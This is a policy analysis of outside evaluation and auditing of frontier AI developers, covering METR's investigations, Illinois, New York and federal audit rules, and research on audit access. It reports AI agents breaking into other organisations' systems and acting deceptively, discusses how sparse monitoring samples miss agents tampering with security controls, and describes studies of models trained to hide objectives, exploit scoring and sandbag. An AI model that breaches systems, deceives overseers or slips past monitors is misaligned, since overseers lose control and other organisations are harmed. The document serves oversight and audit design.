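After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to study the breach. OpenAI did not have to report it to California, because it fell outside the state's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI could therefore decide who investigated, for how long and what they could ask.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Their seven agreed questions were all about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read came from the last week of that period.

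*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the Redwood researcher on the team (Greenblatt, 2026), lists the questions the agreement excluded: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. The agreement also excluded related events during training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

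The team could not query the main model involved either. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the team could study only what the model had already done. They couldn't rerun it with different instructions or in a different setting, which is the usual way to find out what caused a model's behaviour.

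OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1,300 transcripts, each a very long record of one agent's actions and reasoning. To read them all in six days, each researcher would have had to finish about 70 a day. They instead gave much of the work to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". The team mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The researchers caught the error and saw no evidence that it was intentional, but three people couldn't have checked every summary that way.

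OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important except where noted.

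### Precedent or public relations

In online discussions of the report, critics said that these terms prevented a real investigation. They objected that the team was too small and that OpenAI had put the most important questions off limits. Some refused to call the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite its authors back. One asked for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a plane crash.

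The investigators were much more positive. They credited OpenAI with answering their questions openly during a busy period and sharing more data when asked. They had planned to spend two days on site at the end of July, but after they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill them. METR concluded that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of such incidents.

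The investigation was clearly useful for working out what the agents did. According to Fortune (2026), the outside analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, to 37. But the critics are right that the investigation couldn't hold OpenAI to account. Nobody on the team was allowed to assess whether the company had been careless. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their agreement didn't cover checking its claims.

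The work also fell short of what METR had asked for. On 28 July, the day before the team first arrived at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to establish which "motives" had driven an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The seven questions covered the reasons the agents gave in their transcripts, but not how the agents came to have those reasons.

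In a footnote to the report, the researchers admit they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls they made while drafting and editing. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and it was honest of them to disclose the pressure. But the footnote is more troubling than any of the redactions, because readers can see where text is missing but not which sentences the researchers softened. Investigators with a legal right to return would have less reason to soften their reports.

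### One assessment of four companies

METR had used a less restrictive arrangement earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without their developers' permission or control. METR calls this a "rogue deployment".

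The companies answered questionnaires, shared non-public evidence and let METR test internal models with access to their chains of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers. METR organised its findings around what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR was allowed to publish, but METR states that the companies had no editorial control over the public version.

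This design has two advantages over testing a single model before its release. It covers models that a company uses only internally, where most laws are weakest. METR can also repeat the exercise at regular intervals, even if no new product comes out, because it examined the company as a whole. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that this approach looked "much more promising" for assessing misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A regulator could copy the method fairly easily but would have more trouble getting the same cooperation, since any of the four companies could have declined to take part.

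### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes a report on the dangers its own models pose. The argument on misalignment in its August 2026 *Risk Report* has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that, if it did occur, the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

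METR staff reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, ran no tests of their own, and call their review "relatively lightweight". It is therefore better treated as an expert opinion on Anthropic's case than as an audit.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mostly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. Models become more capable every few months, so if limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the conclusion will stop being true unless the safeguards improve at least as quickly.

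METR's reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR couldn't publish the examples, but it could tell readers that they made the monitoring look weaker.

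METR has disagreed with Anthropic more directly on another danger, that AI will take over research and development and speed it up beyond anyone's control. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's case that this risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such disagreements matter because developers usually tie stronger safeguards to these thresholds and normally decide for themselves when their models have reached one.

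### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its competitors did, and said that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings.

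Anthropic gave details of METR's access on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories defined beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

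Evaluators who stay at a company can watch a model from its first training run and see versions that will never go on sale. They can also ask a follow-up question the next day, whereas the team at OpenAI had to wait for another invitation. Shorter visits had already produced results. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI.

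Preparing records for an outsider can itself uncover problems. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. METR hadn't yet looked at that set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

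Both Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the current arrangement look better than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank can't remove them. In the newsletter post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. SE Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and suspects an attempt to evade real oversight. METR's work in the following weeks doesn't support that suspicion very well, since it included published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. The objection about authority still stands, and only a law or a regulator could resolve it.

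Access also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that reviewers need expertise in the system they assess, and that results are hard to compare when reviewers use different methods. She added that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which may make a weaker model perform better than a stronger one.

### The dispute over publication rights

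Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic privately sought significant control over what evaluators could make public, while publicly supporting their independence. It cites two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later.

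Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

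Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms until they know its models better. That is hard to reconcile with the terms of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which came out a week later. METR had worked with Anthropic for a year by then, but its agreement for that review still let the company veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic used neither right, so its reply may describe its practice fairly, though not that contract. METR expected later agreements to have different terms.

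The companies' worry is reasonable. METR's staff have seen confidential material from several direct competitors, and a researcher who understands how one of them trains its models could be valuable to another. The people who spoke to Reuters described two possible precautions. Company employees could observe the evaluators at work, and evaluators could be barred from working at two companies at once. But engineers may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and a ban on working at two companies would make it harder to produce comparisons like METR's report on all four.

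METR's own precautions include sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and limiting knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved in testing it, who refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). These measures reduce the risk but can't remove it. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

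The hardest cases are facts that are both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes a model much better at research, the public would want to know about the risk, but rivals would also want to learn the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, describes such a case. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, it says, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

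| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do to the text | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Withhold non-public evidence | Withheld nothing important beyond what the report notes |
| OpenAI, August | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on site | Redact non-public information | Limited direct quotations to thirty, among other cuts |
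| Anthropic, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part | Made no redactions |
| Anthropic, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published uncut, while the assessment with by far the deepest access to Anthropic lost most of its best evidence. Evaluators who see more confidential material have more that the company will want to remove. With better access, evaluators therefore learn more, but the public does not necessarily, and it has to take more of their conclusions on trust.

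As a partial remedy, METR has negotiated permission to tell readers whether the company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The November assessment includes a table of the evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers then know how much of the argument is hidden, but they still can't check it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Other experts might have read it differently, which is a good reason to let someone besides the company and its chosen evaluator see it. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version without revealing anything to competitors.

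### How independent a small field can be

Evaluators have to be trusted, so it matters who they are. As with the experts the European Commission may appoint, many qualified people have worked for a developer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. In a passage that SE Gyges quotes, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

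SE Gyges credits METR for its candour but argues that METR's staff could not meet the standards that apply to accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally have a conflict of interest, and rules for financial auditors also cover jobs held by close family members. The comparison is fair, but such strict rules work best in a profession large enough to replace the people they exclude. In AI evaluation, they might disqualify many of the people who know what to look for. Until the field grows, disclosure and recusal from particular cases seem more workable than a complete ban. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

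METR is stricter about funding than most auditors. It takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Foundations and individuals fund it through donations, and it earns a small income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. By contrast, Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, a contractor owned by the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it acknowledged that such work shouldn't be funded this way. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine.

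METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth during the few weeks of the OpenAI investigation. It could probably have paid for this itself, since the sum is only about 0.6% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that it had raised in the six months to August. But it depends on the companies for transcripts, desks and future invitations, which it couldn't have bought. A company can influence an evaluator without paying it if the evaluator's work is impossible without the company's consent.

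METR has used its access to contradict the companies that gave it, which is the best evidence of its independence. In May it made a finding against Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic still gave it more access in October. This record is weaker evidence of how another evaluator would behave, or of how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a major release. The companies also choose their evaluators, so one with a reputation for harshness might never get a contract. Illinois's audit law has rules on auditors' independence, but they did not govern any of these engagements.

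### Promises of outside testing

Developers have begun to make their promises in joint declarations. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

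The words "where appropriate" let the signatories decide about testing. The Paris Call also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. A company that signed could therefore refuse to let an evaluator see its most dangerous internal model and still argue that it had kept its commitment. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation had raised the same objection to the companies' earlier promises.

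Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 ways for governments to help fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. New York requires large developers to pay for the state office that oversees them, and a similar levy could pay for evaluators whom the state, not the developer, selects. Access is harder to secure with money alone. The company can still end the arrangement when it dislikes what the evaluators find, unless a government also gives them a right to enter and stay.

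## Illinois and the first compulsory audit of frontier developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Most of its duties resemble those in California and New York, but the audit goes "a significant step further" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

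The bill passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG, a news site that covers technology in state and local government. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, MLex (2026) reports. Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed special interests for the delay, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The companies may have supported the bill partly because the auditor has to check less than some accounts of the law suggest.

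### What the auditor has to check

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the act, which largely repeats California's rules on safety frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal risks, false statements and redactions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) instead describes the new duty as an audit of AI "models", and the governor's office describes it as safety audits of AI systems.

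The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check it directly. But a company's framework must cover how it identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the company followed those procedures. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, so the audit covers them too.

The audit applies to "large frontier developers", which Illinois defines as California does. The duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. For example, a company that has trained a frontier model and first passes the $500 million revenue threshold in 2028 would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, because the definition uses the previous year's revenue. Its duty would begin on 1 April 2029.

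Some of the first reports may not appear until 2029. The Illinois duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work that day would have no past compliance to examine. The act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit.

In Illinois, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027, and the agency must publish a list of those that have. If a company on the list has no audit on its website by 2029, something is probably wrong. Under New York City's hiring law, readers couldn't tell whether an employer that hadn't posted an audit was required to have one, which was one reason the law was so hard to assess.

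### From the choice of auditor to the published report

The developer chooses the auditor and doesn't need the state's approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not, and an auditor who hopes to keep such a contract has a good reason to avoid conclusions the developer would dislike.

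The developer must then give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and keep them confidential. It may also restrict note-taking and stop the auditor from copying or removing anything.

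The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the model, question staff or inspect the company's computer systems. An auditor could argue that the model counts as necessary "material", especially if the company has promised that the model will refuse certain requests. The company could reply that its test records are enough to show whether it followed its procedures. An auditor who lost that argument could confirm the score the company recorded but could not rerun the test.

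The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe any material deviations, explain the reasons for them and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, meaning the procedures and responsible staff meant to ensure that the developer does what it promised. The report has to describe its methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

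However, the act doesn't set a level of assurance, so two auditors could both report substantial compliance after doing very different amounts of work. Auditors of large EU platforms must reach reasonable assurance.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. If officials ask for access to the report, the act lets the company redact what they see, so they may see no more than the public does. A separate clause exempts any "unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests. The drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit, but the act doesn't require companies to hand it over.

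The auditor can check the redactions in the developer's other documents because the limits on redaction are part of Section 10. California has no comparable routine check. In Illinois, though, the developer also decides what to redact from the audit report, and could remove the auditor's criticism of its earlier redactions.

A developer that fails to get an audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a court counted one violation a year, skipping three audits would cost a developer at most $7 million. An unfavourable report brings no automatic penalty, but it could help the attorney general sue the developer for breaking its framework if the relevant passage is not redacted.

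### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will read a random 1% of the work sessions of its internal AI agents each week and investigate anything suspicious. The agents complete 100,000 sessions a week. The auditor finds that staff read 1,000 of them every week, chose them at random and investigated everything suspicious. The developer has kept its promise, so it passes this part of the audit.

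Now suppose that agents tamper with the company's security controls in ten sessions in one week. Each has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that staff read at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

Staff would miss all ten about 90% of the time. They would need to read about 26,000 sessions a week to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An expert judging whether the monitoring was adequate would surely fail it, but the Illinois auditor has to judge only whether the company did the monitoring it described.

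A bold auditor might use the assessment of internal controls to point out that a rule sets too small a sample. But the act asks for recommendations on how to ensure compliance, and a company can comply fully with such a rule. Most auditors of the EU's large platforms kept to the question of compliance even though the law allowed them to go further, and auditors in Illinois may well do the same.

There is a reasonable case for starting with compliance. Two competent auditors should be able to agree on whether staff read 1,000 sessions. To decide whether a company has reduced risk enough, they also need a reliable way to measure the risk and a view on how much is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes OpenAI's proposal for federal rules on related grounds, saying that the proposed audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist.

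That argument is weaker when a failure is obvious. Even without an agreed limit on catastrophic risk, an auditor can see that a 1% sample will usually miss a rare problem. METR's reviewers criticised Anthropic's evidence and monitoring while agreeing with its overall conclusion, which shows that experts can usefully assess adequacy without giving a pass or fail. Auditing only compliance may even encourage weaker frameworks, because a company that expects an audit has another reason to promise only what it can easily do.

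### Who checks the auditors

An AI auditor will depend heavily on each client because there are few large frontier developers. A firm that audits three of them could lose a third of its audit income by offending one. A developer may look for another auditor after an unfavourable report, and the act neither restricts this nor requires the developer to explain the change.

If Illinois discovered that an auditor had done poor work, the shortage of qualified firms might make it hard to find another with the necessary expertise and no close ties to the company. The law also gives the agency no power to license auditors or bar bad ones.

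Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to an established body of rules, but frontier AI has no accepted counterpart. Accountants can borrow general rules on how to collect and document evidence, but those rules don't cover how many agent sessions a company should monitor or how to judge the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities.

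In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed several remedies, including a programme to accredit auditors at different levels and in different specialities, and funding for independent studies of audit quality. Experts would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Firms that lack some of the skills needed could form consortia. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

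Its most ambitious proposal is an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the body's standards. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned large consulting fees from the company while approving its misleading accounts.

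The PCAOB writes standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can bar firms that fall short. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring auditors. Illinois could copy these two rules before better tests for AI exist.

Financial auditing still has serious problems. In about 46% of the audits the PCAOB reviewed in its 2023 inspections, auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the failure rate across all audits is probably lower. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used leaked information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. One source was a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired, which supports the case for a waiting period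 between working for a regulator and working for a firm it inspects.

This record supports creating an overseer, but not expecting too much from one. Companies still pay their financial auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, but inspectors can reopen the audit files and find faults. In Illinois, a developer could make such inspections very difficult by barring its auditor from copying or keeping evidence. An overseer would need the power to examine that evidence at the developer's offices, or it could inspect little except the auditor's conclusions.

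### State plans for accredited auditors

In September 2026 California set up some of the oversight of AI auditors that Illinois lacks. MLex reports that Governor Newsom approved two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. The first creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, and the second a framework for organisations that assess AI systems and models. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, though they would prefer national standards.

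BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that California was creating an audit regime before the necessary infrastructure existed, and that separate state standards would add fragmentation. The first objection is stronger against Illinois, which made audits compulsory without creating a way to accredit auditors. California's laws are partly an attempt to build that infrastructure. State standards could conflict, but if every state waits for the others, auditors will have no standards.

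A New York bill would combine compulsory audits with accreditation. State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373 on 15 May 2026, and A11636 is its counterpart in the Assembly. Under the bill (New York State Senate, 2026), a large developer would hire a "third party verifier" every year to check whether the developer had followed its own framework. At first it could choose any verifier with which it had no financial ties. From 2029 it would have to choose a state-accredited one.

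The state would set rules on conflicts of interest and could bar verifiers' employees from taking jobs at frontier developers for a time afterwards. It would also specify how much access verifiers get, which could determine whether they may test a model. Officials could inspect the full, unredacted report on request. The verifier would publish the summary, so the developer would have less control over how the public learnt of a bad result.

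New York's verifier would also have to check the company's redactions, compare its public statements with the findings, and identify parts of the framework that are too vague. That last task would help with promises so loose that nobody can tell whether a company has broken them, but not with the 1% sample, because the problem there is its size rather than vague wording.

The bill went to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology when Gounardes introduced it. If it has not passed when the legislature's two-year term ends at the end of December 2026, it will lapse, and supporters would need to reintroduce it in January.

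### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require audits of both compliance and adequacy. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the federal bill in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It uses the same training threshold as Illinois, 10^26 operations, but its financial tests include spending on AI.

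Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years would need a yearly federal compliance audit. A start-up that had spent $1.2 billion but earned only $60 million would need this audit, although it would be too small for the Illinois one. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a continuing assessment of whether their safety measures were adequate.

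Only an "independent verification organisation" with a federal licence could make that assessment. To get a licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would still hire the organisation, but the Under Secretary and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the text before officials had seen it.

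| | Illinois act | New York bill | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with Section 10 | Compliance with the framework, redactions and public statements | Compliance with the framework | Whether safety measures are good enough |
| Who may do it | Competent firm with no financial interest | Accredited firm from 2029 | Competent firm with no financial interest | Federally licensed organisation |
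| Access | Materials | Materials, plus access that the state specifies | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| What officials can see | Redacted report | Full report on request | Clauses conflict | Full report |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |

The bill defines adequate safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year. If the model also speeds up medical research enough to save 11 lives a year, it would pass a simple comparison of lives saved and lost. But both numbers would be guesses, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. The definition makes the judgement explicit, but an assessor who accepted a developer's optimistic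 forecast of the benefits could justify a great deal of danger.

Assessors would have to report at least every six months. If an assessor sent its findings on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to explain how it planned to fix any problems. The assessor would then have a week to judge the plan, and by 31 March the developer would have to send the government its response and publish a redacted version of the assessment. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. These rules would fit AI better than a yearly audit. Brundage and colleagues likewise want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change.

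Under the bill, developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to an assessment. The bill sets no direct fine for leaving a recommended fix undone, though regulations could make some fixes compulsory. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

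Assessors would also get broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they had assessed. Without it, firms might refuse the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity removes one reason to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. That threat will work only if the Under Secretary has enough staff to notice poor assessments before something goes wrong.

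### The override of state law

In exchange for these federal duties, states would lose the power to adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have limited the override to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill has no expiry date.

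The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the override as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Developers would have one set of definitions and one main regulator. The public would gain some protection, such as a requirement that developers report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. That rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI did not have to report to California. State attorneys general could also request federal reports and bring cases under the federal law.

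But the override would take effect before the federal requirements that replace the state rules. If Congress passed the same text on 1 March 2027, states would lose these powers that day, while developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. In the meantime, California could not enforce its framework rules, and the Illinois audits could not begin in January 2028 as planned. The adequacy assessments would take longer still, because their one-year period would start only once the government had licensed an organisation able to take on a client.

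The training threshold of 10^26 operations is also a problem, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, and no state could set a lower one for its own rules on catastrophic risk, so only Congress could close the gap. The sponsors could fix both problems and keep a national standard by delaying the override until the federal duties begin and letting the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction.

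Illinois was more cautious about deferring to federal law. A developer may comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by that month, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A new Congress would then have about a year to pass a replacement before the Illinois audits begin.

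## How much access an auditor needs: an experiment and proposed levels of assurance

The Illinois act entitles an auditor to the necessary "materials" but not expressly to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own terms for the evaluators they invited. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much each kind of access improves an audit. The improvement depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

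### The argument against black-box audits

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor will probably miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

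With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the output towards a failure, and search in that direction. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such searches on open models, whose weights anyone can download. This weakens the argument for giving auditors the weights a little, because an auditor without them could do the same, although an attack found on one model won't always work on a different model.

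Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. Reading its answers can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. Finding no trace in the model's internal values of whether a user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading those values were still imperfect.

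*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box tests as the minimum for any audit and says that the same test works on any model, however its developer built it. But it does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

### Contests to find a hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this with a game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to the discovery, while the team with only an interface to the model missed it. This supports the case for deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the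 difference. In a separate game, black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, and white-box access did worse. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

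With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool that gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue, outside the chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on models with more robust training against confession.

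One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. A black-box tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model was trained.

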